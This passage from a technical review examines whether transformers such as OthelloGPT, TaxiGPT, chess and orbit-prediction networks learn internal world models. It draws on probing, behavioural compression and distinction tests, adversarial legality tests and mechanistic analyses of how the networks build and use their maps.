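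Some of this advantage is built into the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output words. More strikingly, when the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input but struggled with complex reasoning. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face that reproduces a small example on an open model, describes a case where the model had to recognise Spanish. The edit disrupted the model's ability to explicitly report the language and reason flexibly about it, but left automatic processing of the language intact.

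A representation outside the J-space can therefore still affect behaviour. In another experiment, the model read a passage in the past tense. If its task was to say when the events took place, "past" appeared in the J-space as it read. "Past" never appeared when the model only had to continue the passage, but the continuation was still in the right tense. OthelloGPT's board may be closer to this second case, because the board controls the network's moves but the network has no way to report it.

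The study offers only indirect evidence about world states. The standard lens finds concepts that a single token can name, such as "rugby", "past" or an intermediate result in arithmetic. It can therefore follow one named variable, but no single token names the state of a 64-square board or the arrangement of 16 words on a grid. The maps in Park and colleagues' prompts may lie outside the J-space, and worked examples may move them into it. This would explain why a model can have a readable map and still fail to reason with it, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

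## Inferring a world model from behaviour alone

Probes and edits need a network's activations, which the developers of many large models do not release. A behavioural trace needs only queries, which sometimes also return the probability of each output. A high rate of legal moves, the most obvious thing to measure in such a trace, can be very weak evidence of a world model.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, even if someone gets four in a row. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random without tracking the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

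### Histories with the same future

Vafa and colleagues treat the world as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states with a rule that gives the next state for each state and token. An illegal token leads to a reject state that no later token can leave. In Othello, the state is the board position and the player to move. In their taxi data, it is the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

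John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s that two histories lead to the same state of the smallest deterministic finite automaton that recognises a language exactly when they allow the same continuations. A researcher can therefore check whether a network treats two histories as the same state by comparing the continuations it allows after each.

Suppose a town has one street with four intersections, A, B, C and D, from west to east. A taxi can drive east or west but cannot leave the street at either end.

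| Intersection | Legal next turns | "East, east" | "West, west" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | East | Legal | Illegal |
| B | East or west | Legal | Illegal |
| C | East or west | Illegal | Legal |
| D | West | Illegal | Legal |

B and C allow the same next turns, so a test has to look two turns ahead to tell them apart.

The compression test takes two histories that end in the same state. For example, "east, east, west" and "east, west, east" both lead from A to B. A network that has recovered the map should accept the same continuations after both. In the main experiments, a network accepts a continuation if it gives every token a probability above 0.01. Suppose the network gives the two turns of "east, east" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 after the first history, but 0.5 and 0.003 after the second. It then accepts the continuation only after the first history, even though the taxi is at B in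 both cases, so this pair scores 0.

The distinction test takes histories that end in different states, such as B and C, and uses the shortest continuations that separate them. These are legal from B but become illegal from C only at the final turn. Of the continuations up to three turns long, only "east, east" qualifies. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after the history ending at B and rejects after the one ending at C. Of the continuations that separate the two histories according to the network, precision is the share that also separate them on the map. If the network separates the histories by "east, east" and also by "west, east", which is legal from both intersections, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5.

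A network has to do well on both tests. A program that always accepts both turns passes the compression test perfectly because it treats all histories alike, but its recall is 0.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took pickup and drop-off points from real taxi rides and generated three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths after randomly changing the length of each street to imitate traffic, and random walks. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and then the compass direction of every turn. For each set they trained two transformers, with 89.3 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and analysed whichever predicted new routes better.

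| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Parameters | 89.3 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Legal next turns | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe for current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

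The legal-turn scores are rounded, and no network was perfect. The shortest-path network found the true shortest path for 97% of the origin-destination pairs it had not seen in training. The random-walk network, which later work calls TaxiGPT, told different states apart almost perfectly but failed the compression test for half of the states. Its compression score was 1.00 when the test covered only the next turn.

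Low scores on these tests can exaggerate a network's errors. A network trained on shortest paths may give a very low probability to a legal turn because it leads away from the destination, and the distinction test counts this as a failure to recall the map. The compression test is also strict. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of histories, and a single turn below the threshold was enough for the pair to fail. If continuations had 50 turns and mismatches occurred independently at one turn in 2,000, about half of all pairs would fail, so even quite rare errors could produce a score of 0.50.

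Vafa and colleagues used the random-walk network to generate routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections, then tried to reconstruct a single map that fit them all. Their algorithm kept the true intersections and used the true streets wherever it could. When a route included an impossible turn, the algorithm added a street that made as much of the remaining route valid as possible. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and many that would have needed flyovers above other streets. As a control, they took valid routes and changed one turn at random in 20% of them, the same share as were invalid among the network's routes. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors at single turns do not explain the result, though errors that follow some pattern still could.

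They also tested the networks on detours. While a network generated a route, they sometimes replaced its chosen turn with another legal one. In the adversarial version, the replacement was always the legal turn the network had rated least likely. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

| Network | No detours | Adversarial, 10% of turns | Adversarial, 75% of turns | Random, 75% of turns |
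|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 51% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City", and that generative models "can perform impressive tasks with incoherent world models". The networks are fragile, but a behavioural test cannot distinguish a bad map from bad use of a good one. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found that the random-walk network does contain a faithful map. The taxi data remain a useful benchmark. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses them to evaluate a new training method because they reveal broken routes that next-turn accuracy misses.

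Vafa and colleagues then tested both versions of OthelloGPT, which they describe as performing similarly on legal moves and board probes. The two versions scored very differently on the compression and distinction tests. The version trained on random legal games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, and at least 97% of its games stayed legal even when the researchers replaced half of its moves. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and at most 5% of its games stayed legal when they replaced 10% of its moves.

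They also adapted the tests to large language models, using puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues had exactly the same meaning, it often judged a new statement to be possible after one set and impossible after the other. Its compression score was 0.21. The eight models in the comparison, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 0.08 and 0.53.

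### Forcing chess networks into illegal moves

The compression and distinction scores depend on the chosen probability threshold. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* avoids this dependence by searching for counterexamples. It defines a network as sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal history, so one illegal move after a legal history shows that a network is unsound.

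In the experiments, an adversary played White against 24 chess networks of 86 million parameters each. It always chose the legal move that led the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. It played 1,000 games against each network, starting from ten-move openings in that network's training data. The adversary succeeded in a game if the network made an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game had ended.

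None of the networks was sound, including those with nearly perfect board probes. One was trained on 10 million random games to predict all the legal continuations at once, and a linear board probe was trained along with it. Both additions were meant to help it learn the rules. On new games, 99.89% of its moves were legal and the probe's accuracy rounded to 100%, but the adversary succeeded in 98.8% of games. The network made an illegal move in 36.1% and wrongly ended the game in the rest. Many of the networks also became extremely unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data, which one would not expect if they relied only on the board.

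Networks trained on human games seemed more robust. The adversary succeeded in about 35% of games against a network trained on 16 million of them, again with a nearly perfect probe. But when the games began with 60 random legal moves, it succeeded in 80%. The paper attributes the apparent robustness to such networks predicting good moves as well as legal ones, which keeps them in familiar positions where they rarely make mistakes.

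How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on the choice of adversary. The adversarial detours from the taxi study worked about as well as random moves. Against a network trained on 10 million random games with ordinary next-token prediction, detours succeeded in 51.6% of games, random moves in 67.3%, and the search for illegal replies in 97.2%. A network that handles detours correctly may therefore still have serious gaps.

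A different adversary chose the moves that made the board probe least accurate. This should have caused many illegal moves if the network picked its moves from the board that the probe reads, but it was often less effective than playing random moves. Even when the adversary did cause an illegal move, the probe was usually right. For the network trained on human games, only 2.3% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. The paper concludes that in most of these networks the board has no causal role in choosing the next move.

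That conclusion is too strong. The probes read only the last layer, which is followed only by the linear map to the output, and the experiments did not edit the activations. A network could use its representation of the board in the middle layers and still carry a copy to the last layer that no longer affects the move. In a different chess network, Davis and colleagues changed the predicted moves by editing the board representation at earlier layers. The adversarial games do show that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee legal play.

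### Does a network that predicts orbits learn Newton's laws?

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from geometric patterns in their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the same orbits with laws of force and motion, which also applied to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) tests whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's laws.

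A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. At every time step it received the coordinates of the planets and their sun and had to predict the next positions. On new solar systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

Their test, the inductive bias probe, measures how a network generalises from very little data. Unlike the probes discussed so far, it does not read activations. Many functions fit any small set of examples, and the one a network learns reveals its inductive bias, the kind of function it tends to learn. A network that represents orbits by their Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities) should tend to learn functions of that state.

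Vafa and colleagues built 100 small datasets of 100 examples each, in which the correct output was a simple function of the Newtonian state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each and compared the copies' predictions on new orbits. If the network generalised from the state, orbits in similar states should have received similar predictions across the 100 copies. Instead, orbits in very different states often received similar predictions, and orbits in nearly the same state received different ones.

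They then asked the network for the force on each planet. According to Newton's law of gravitation, the strength of this force is

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. They fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces along the orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. Next, they fine-tuned it on force strengths from about 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When they applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that received the true state, they recovered Newton's law all five times.

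The second force test may require information that the data barely contain. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so even a predictor that applied Newton's laws perfectly could hardly work out the strength of the force from the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the training data. The problem also cannot explain the poor results for our own solar system, because there they scaled the forces along each orbit to a maximum of 1, which removes the effect of the planet's mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and its predictions again followed a wrong law.

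*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure to how such networks are built and trained. The orbit network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so nothing in its design indicated that neighbouring bins are close together in space. The paper identifies three general biases that the transformer lacked: spatial smoothness, spatial stability, and temporal locality, which is a preference for recent observations. Transformers given these biases learned a Newtonian model, although none of them specifies the law of gravitation. The original result therefore does not establish a limit on what a transformer can learn from orbits.

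Vafa and colleagues also applied the test to Othello. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned networks on 100 examples. One score measures whether a network gives the same answer for two move orders that lead to the same board, and another measures whether it gives different answers for different boards. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had made the network worse at telling boards apart.

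A likely reason is that predicting legal moves does not always require knowing the full board. The trained transformer scored 0.63 on pairs of boards with different legal moves but only 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves. It tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as the same board, much as a network might merge intersections B and C on the four-intersection street. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned another kind of network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the true one.

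Learning Othello still helped with other tasks. When the same kind of transformer was fine-tuned to predict which colour had more discs, one that had already learned the game reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started untrained. Both results are possible because fine-tuning tests which information a network uses most easily for a new task. A network could encode the whole board and still rely on something simpler when it has only 100 examples.

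Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of the force test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the coordinates of an orbit at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, and had to predict the remaining values. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. Symbolic regression gave simpler formulas than it had for the orbit network, but did not recover Newton's law.

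### Extracting transition probabilities from an agent's choices

These tests start from a known world and check whether a network's behaviour fits it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, one can instead calculate the rules of the world from an agent's choices. The paper also requires more of a world model than a readable state. The model must approximate the transition rule, which is the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

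The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the full state and follows a deterministic policy, which gives one action for each combination of goal and history. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

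The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest that any policy could achieve. An agent with δ = 0 is optimal, and one with δ = 0.4 has at least 60% of the best possible chance. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works or how it learned.

Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 70% of pushes and then closes again. We do not know this figure and want to find it from the robot's choices. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

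- press a button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times
- push the door once, then push it ten more times and have it open at most k times

The robot cannot affect how often the door opens, so its best option is the more probable one. Its first action reveals which option it has chosen. We ask again with different values of k and look for the value at which the choice changes.

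| k | Probability of more than k openings | Probability of at most k openings | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | More than k |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.35 | More than k |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.62 | At most k |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.85 | At most k |

With 10 attempts, an optimal robot switches at k = 7. Richens and colleagues estimate the probability as (k − ½) divided by the number of attempts, which gives 6.5/10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts, the robot switches at k = 70, and the estimate is 0.695. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome yields the whole transition rule.

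A less competent robot might switch at a slightly different point. With δ = 0.4, its chance of success at k = 7 must be at least 0.6 × 0.62 = 0.37. The worse option has a chance of 0.38, so the robot may still choose it. The worse option falls short of the requirement at k = 6 and k = 8, so the robot must switch at 7 or 8, which gives an estimate of 0.65 or 0.75.

In general, if p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the error satisfies

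|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof derives this bound for a simpler estimate, k divided by the number of attempts, which gives 0.7 or 0.8 here. Ten attempts correspond to a depth of n = 21, because each attempt has two subgoals (reach the door and push it, then get the required result) and the first action adds one more. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.4, the error is at most √(0.42/12), or about 0.19. With 100 attempts, n is 201 and the bound falls to 0.06. For any δ below 1, deep enough goals make the error arbitrarily small. The policy of an agent that is competent at long sequences of subgoals must therefore encode an accurate model.

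Rare events are an exception. If the door opened on only 1% of pushes, there would be a 90% chance of no openings in ten pushes, and an optimal robot would make the same choices as if the door never opened. An agent that handles only short goals does not need to distinguish a rare event from an impossible one.

An agent needs no world model if all its goals concern the state immediately after its next action. To act optimally, it only has to know which action is best, not how probable the outcome is. In a world where every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal, whether the outcome has a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. Richens and colleagues use such worlds to prove that no procedure can infer any limits on the transition probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is optimal.

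One experiment tested a simplified version of the extraction procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. With goals of depth 10, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents to 0.066 for the most experienced. For the most experienced agents, it fell to 0.032 at depth 100 and then barely changed. All the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, so the procedure can work under weaker conditions than the proof requires. However, these agents planned with an explicit model learned from exploration. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, but does not test it on a network without an explicit model.

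*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly between actions, although the estimates are less accurate because such an agent can avoid committing to the better option. It also covers worlds the agent only partly observes, where the policy may not determine the true transition probabilities. For example, if every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy may not depend on those probabilities.

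The theorem is a much better argument for world models than Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators. As Richens and colleagues point out, under the older theorem a policy would count as a model even if it took the same action in every state. Their theorem also challenges Brooks's hope that agents could avoid world models by reacting directly to the world, at least for agents that can handle many long goals. It does not apply directly to a language model, which has no fixed and fully observed set of states and has not been shown to meet the competence requirement.

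### Why an extracted model need not be a readable map

The extraction procedure combines many separate choices. We estimated how often the door opens by asking the robot about several values of k and finding where its answer changed, so no single answer contained the number 0.7. In principle, the robot could be a huge lookup table that lists an action for every goal and history. If the table met the competence requirement, the theorem would apply to it, even though no entry would represent the door or its probability of opening.

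The same could be true of a neural network. Given one goal, its activations only have to determine the next action. A probe trained on those activations might find no direction for the probability of opening, even though we could calculate it by running the network on many goals. Such a network might not meet the definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, which requires a simple readout from the activations. A network with limited space would clearly benefit from storing the probability once and reusing it, but the theorem does not prove that training will produce this solution. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

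The procedure can also miss a world model that an agent does have. If the agent represents the world accurately but plans badly, its choices may not meet the competence requirement, and the extracted probabilities may be wrong. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could still find the model in such a case.

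## How networks compute and use their internal maps

Even when researchers can decode the board from a network's activations and see that it predicts legal moves, they still have to trace the computation to learn how the network gets from one to the other. They look for the neurons and attention heads that compute the map, and for the later parts of the network that use it.

### OthelloGPT's many local rules

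An ordinary Othello program keeps one board and updates it after every move. OthelloGPT cannot work this way, because an attention head can read earlier positions only at its own depth in the network, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Suppose the network completes the board for move 20 at its fifth layer. At move 21, a head in the third layer can read only what that layer received at move 20, when the board was still incomplete. The network therefore has to build each new board from partial results within its eight layers.

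*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) concluded that the network probably does this with many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one neuron in the second layer responds when the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is correct if the discs on A4 and D4 enclose those on B4 and C4, which then flip. But the neuron responds whatever the discs' colours, so it sometimes does so when nothing flips, and later layers have to correct the result. The rule also doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

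*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the case study that traced this rule, only hypothesizes that the network computes the rest of the board with similar rules. A probe's reading of a square often switches back and forth over the first five layers, which supports the hypothesis because one would expect such switching if the network were adding up many unreliable rules. The 2024 report does not rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm.

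The evidence for local rules is stronger in the next step, where the network uses the board to find legal moves. A move is legal if it completes any of several patterns. The corner A1, for example, has 18 patterns, because lines run from it in three directions and each can enclose one to six discs. The whole board has 1,036. Neurons in the fifth to seventh layers detected 75.2% of these patterns, with F1 scores above 0.99. Calling such neurons "heuristics" is misleading, because a neuron that detects a complete pattern implements part of the rules of Othello.

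### Tests of the local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* searches for such neurons by fitting a decision tree to each one. The tree predicts a neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, such as "Is E2 mine?" In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately after well-explained neurons were replaced with their trees, but removing the neurons made it much worse.

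A second experiment tested whether the neurons do what their trees describe. For each of the 60 playable squares, two patterns that make the square legal were chosen, and the neurons that respond to the first were silenced. The square's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 28.7% of positions where only the first pattern applied, and in 9.4% of positions where only the second did. The neurons therefore matter more for their own patterns, but the network usually still had another way to find the move. The unexplained part may include rules with five or more conditions, which a tree with four questions cannot express.

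A similar test for flipped discs failed. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) looked for neurons that respond when a certain number of "mine" discs lie in a certain direction before a "yours" disc. For each move, Maar kept the neurons whose rules applied and replaced the other neurons' activations with their averages. Keeping these neurons reproduced the layer's changes no better than replacing every neuron, except in later layers, where the method kept many neurons. Maar considers this only mild evidence against the idea that single neurons carry out readable rules, because the experiment covered only one family of rules and the code may have contained an error.

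Maar had more success with the attention heads, which seem to copy each disc's colour from earlier moves. They give more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. In one game, the network had the wrong colour for D3 at the 19th move, and attention corrected it using information from the 16th move, which had flipped that disc. A simplified version of this mechanism matched the real attention layers on the colour of 81.8% of occupied squares. This procedure is more general than a list of special cases, although different heads cover different regions of the board.

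### One board for several games

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, studied what happens when one network has to learn two sets of rules. They trained networks of OthelloGPT's size on equal mixtures of two games, usually standard Othello and one of three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line.
- In DelFlank, enclosed discs disappear, and players may place a disc next to any disc of their own.
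- Iago has the standard rules, but scrambles which token stands for which square.

The networks used largely the same board representation for both games. A linear probe trained on standard Othello could be used to edit the board in NoMidFlip or DelFlank almost as well as a probe trained on that variant. For Iago, the probe directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03 with the standard ones, but rotating one set to match the other raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. When Chawla and colleagues fed in standard games and applied a single rotation to the activations, the network predicted the corresponding moves in Iago's scrambled tokens almost perfectly. Its board representation therefore does not depend on which token stands for each square.

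Standard Othello and NoMidFlip produce different boards only after a move encloses three or more discs in a line. Many sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards, so the network has to take both boards into account. Chawla and colleagues found that the fourth layer's MLP writes a signal about which game is more likely, almost entirely on squares where the two boards differ. An attention head in the fifth layer then passes this signal to later computations.

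To test this account, they edited the signal in games whose moves so far were consistent with both standard Othello and NoMidFlip. They then considered the next moves that were legal under only one of the two rule sets, and measured the share of probability on those legal in standard Othello. This share was 48% without an edit, 68% when they edited the signal towards standard Othello, and 1% when they edited it towards NoMidFlip. Editing a different head in the same layer had no effect.

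The network handled DelFlank differently. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in standard Othello after ten moves. When Chawla and colleagues gave the network longer sequences that were legal in both games, it treated them as standard Othello. A probe read the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Edits at the second layer raised accuracy for the DelFlank board to 77%, but edits at the fifth layer did not change which game's moves the network predicted. A network may therefore keep two possible boards only if the training data often require both.

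### Can local rules add up to a world model?

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell (2025) doubts that OthelloGPT has a world model. Mitchell accepts that the network encodes the board and uses this encoding to choose moves, but thinks a world model should also be abstract and easy to use for answering questions. If the network relies on a bag of heuristics, it is closer to Ptolemy's epicycles than to a modern orrery. Such heuristics are specific to one version of the game and would not easily adapt to a 10 × 10 board.

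The local rules arguably form a world model because they all work on the same representation of the board. Early rules write to it and later ones read from it, so editing one disc in it changes the moves that depend on that disc, even on boards that no game could reach. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition concerns whether a network represents the state and uses it, and sets no limit on how complicated the computation may be. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a network trained on Sudoku. Its local constraint checkers work on a shared linear representation, organised by the units that Sudoku's rules apply to instead of by single cells.

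Local rules may also be close to the best solution available to OthelloGPT, as a reader suggested in the comments on the 2024 report. A transformer has no loop that could apply one pattern detector to each square, so even a general rule would need many copies. The 10 × 10 board is also an unfair test of abstraction, because OthelloGPT has no tokens for the extra squares and could not play on them whatever it had learned. MetaOthello is a better test. Its networks did reuse one internal board representation across different rules and tokens, though only after training on both games.

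OthelloGPT therefore has a model of the board's state, but there is no good evidence that it has one general rule for updating it. Mitchell's objection is much stronger against the claim of a general rule than against the claim of a board model. Networks can also learn more than local rules. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the chess network Leela Chess Zero represents future optimal moves internally, and that its choice of move depends on these representations in some positions. Beckmann and Queloz argue that one network can combine memorised fragments, heuristics and more general mechanisms, so researchers should ask which of these handles a given task.

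### TaxiGPT's map of Manhattan

TaxiGPT provides better evidence of a transition rule. Beckmann and colleagues studied the version trained on random walks, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. They averaged the activations from many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average to get one direction for each of 4,516 intersections. To locate the taxi on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method identified the correct intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections tested.

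They then tested whether the network uses this position by "teleporting" the taxi. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, and its destination is one block to the east. The destination is also one block north of another intersection, T. We edit the activations at layer 11:

h ← h + 1.5 u(T) − 1.5 u(X)

Here u(T) and u(X) are the directions for the two intersections. If the network uses the encoded position, it should now predict "north" instead of "east". The edited network chose the correct move from T in 93% of 200 such cases, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections and 0% without the edit.

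Beckmann and colleagues tested in two ways whether the map also includes streets. First, they inserted an intersection's direction into a short prompt, fed in a legal move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested and was among the top five for 93.3%. Second, they trained a linear probe for each of the eight compass moves to predict where that move would lead. At intersections left out of training, the probes were right 89.2% of the time, even though the test included moves the taxi did not take.

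The probes had never seen those intersections as starting points, so they could not have memorised the streets leaving them. In the first test, changing the encoded intersection affected which intersection the network represented next. Together, the tests indicate that TaxiGPT has learned much of the transition rule as well as the intersections.

The network computes the taxi's current position from its own recent position estimates. When Beckmann and colleagues erased these estimates from rides of 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the latest estimate raised it to 60.0%, and keeping the latest six raised it to 91.7%. Erasing the directions for the past moves had almost no effect, so the network does not recalculate the whole route from the list of turns.

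To choose among the legal moves, TaxiGPT uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. They sorted rides into 16 groups by the bearing θ of the destination and averaged the activations in each group, after removing differences between intersections. If μ(b) is the average for group b, two directions define the compass:

v₁ = Σ cos(θ(b)) μ(b)  and  v₂ = Σ sin(θ(b)) μ(b)

The angle of the activations in the plane of v₁ and v₂ gives the bearing of the destination, with a median error of 18.1 degrees at layer 16. Setting this compass to a chosen bearing made the taxi travel roughly that way. Removing the compass cut the share of rides that reached their destination from 94% to 23% when the destination was 18 to 32 moves away. More than 99% of moves were still legal, so the network can follow the streets without the compass.

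Another direction controls how much the taxi wanders. TaxiGPT learned from random walks, so its routes to the destination averaged 3.72 times the shortest distance. An edit along this direction reduced the average to 1.26 times, although slightly fewer rides ended at the destination. Some of the network's roundabout driving therefore comes from imitating its training routes rather than from a bad map.

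### How an accurate map leads to illegal moves

TaxiGPT stores its intersections in superposition. Of the residual stream's 1,600 dimensions, 244 contain 90% of the variation among the intersection directions. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, so activity along one direction also registers on the other at about 67% of its strength.

If the signal for the taxi's true intersection has a strength of 500, the reading for its nearest neighbour is 335. Noise has to favour the neighbour by more than 165 to make it more active and so confuse the two. The table compares this with an intersection whose direction is almost at right angles to the true one (8% overlap).

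| Strength of the true signal | Noise needed to favour the nearest neighbour | Noise needed to favour an almost unrelated intersection |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 165 | 460 |
| 250 | 83 | 230 |
| 170 | 56 | 156 |

When the signal is strong, the network is likely to confuse the true intersection only with close neighbours, which usually have the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves and found that 91% of the directions were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. They call this affordance packing, because an "affordance" is an action that a situation allows.

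Suppose the taxi is at an intersection where it can go only north or east, but noise makes the network represent a different intersection with the same two options. Either move is still legal, and the network can then use its earlier position estimates to recover the taxi's actual position. Most position errors are harmless in this way. If the signal weakens further, the representation of a less similar intersection can become the most active, and a move that is legal there may be illegal where the taxi actually is.

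Beckmann and colleagues let the network generate its own rides, as in the original map reconstruction. It reached the destination on 81% of them and made an illegal move on 8.5%. Four kinds of failure account for about 94% of the illegal moves. The last column shows the share of the probability on illegal moves that disappeared when they removed the noise but kept the true signal.

| Failure | Share of illegal moves | What happens inside the network | Illegal probability removed |
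|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong intersection with moderate overlap becomes most active | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection stays most active, but others still promote illegal moves | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | A wrong intersection with almost no overlap becomes most active | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | A signal to stop appears late in the ride, along with strong noise | 74% |

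Most of the failures occurred in situations that training had hardly covered. The destinations were typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in the training data. On normal rides, 0.1% of positions came after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go. On the test rides, 5.4% of positions were of this kind, but they accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves. The position signal was much weaker in these cases. Choosing a more distant destination while keeping everything else the same usually weakened the signal too, but Beckmann and colleagues do not know why.

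They also tried strengthening the signal by adding the direction for the taxi's true intersection after every move. This raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on the adversarial detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%. The network performed better with the same map and weights, which supports their diagnosis. But the experimenters had to supply the taxi's true position, which the network could not do itself, and more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed.

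### What the failed behavioural tests measured

Vafa and colleagues took a failed compression test as evidence that the network did not represent two routes as ending at the same intersection. Beckmann and colleagues read out the position the network represented at the end of each route in 146 pairs. Both positions matched the true intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

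The errors arose during the continuations. Beckmann and colleagues tested this by keeping 60 pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changing only the destination. The compression score fell from 0.983 for the nearest destinations to 0.167 for the farthest, and illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. The starting position was still correct for both routes in 419 of 420 cases. The score therefore depended mainly on how hard the rest of the ride was, and was a poor measure of whether the network had recognised the shared intersection.

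Detours caused failures in a similar way. Repeated turns away from the destination weakened the position signal because they left the taxi far from its goal late in the ride, on a route unlike those in training. A single forced turn did not noticeably weaken the signal.

Much of the original critique still holds. TaxiGPT navigates unreliably, and an accurate internal map is of little use when a route includes a street that does not exist. But this network's incoherent routes do not imply that its internal map is incoherent.

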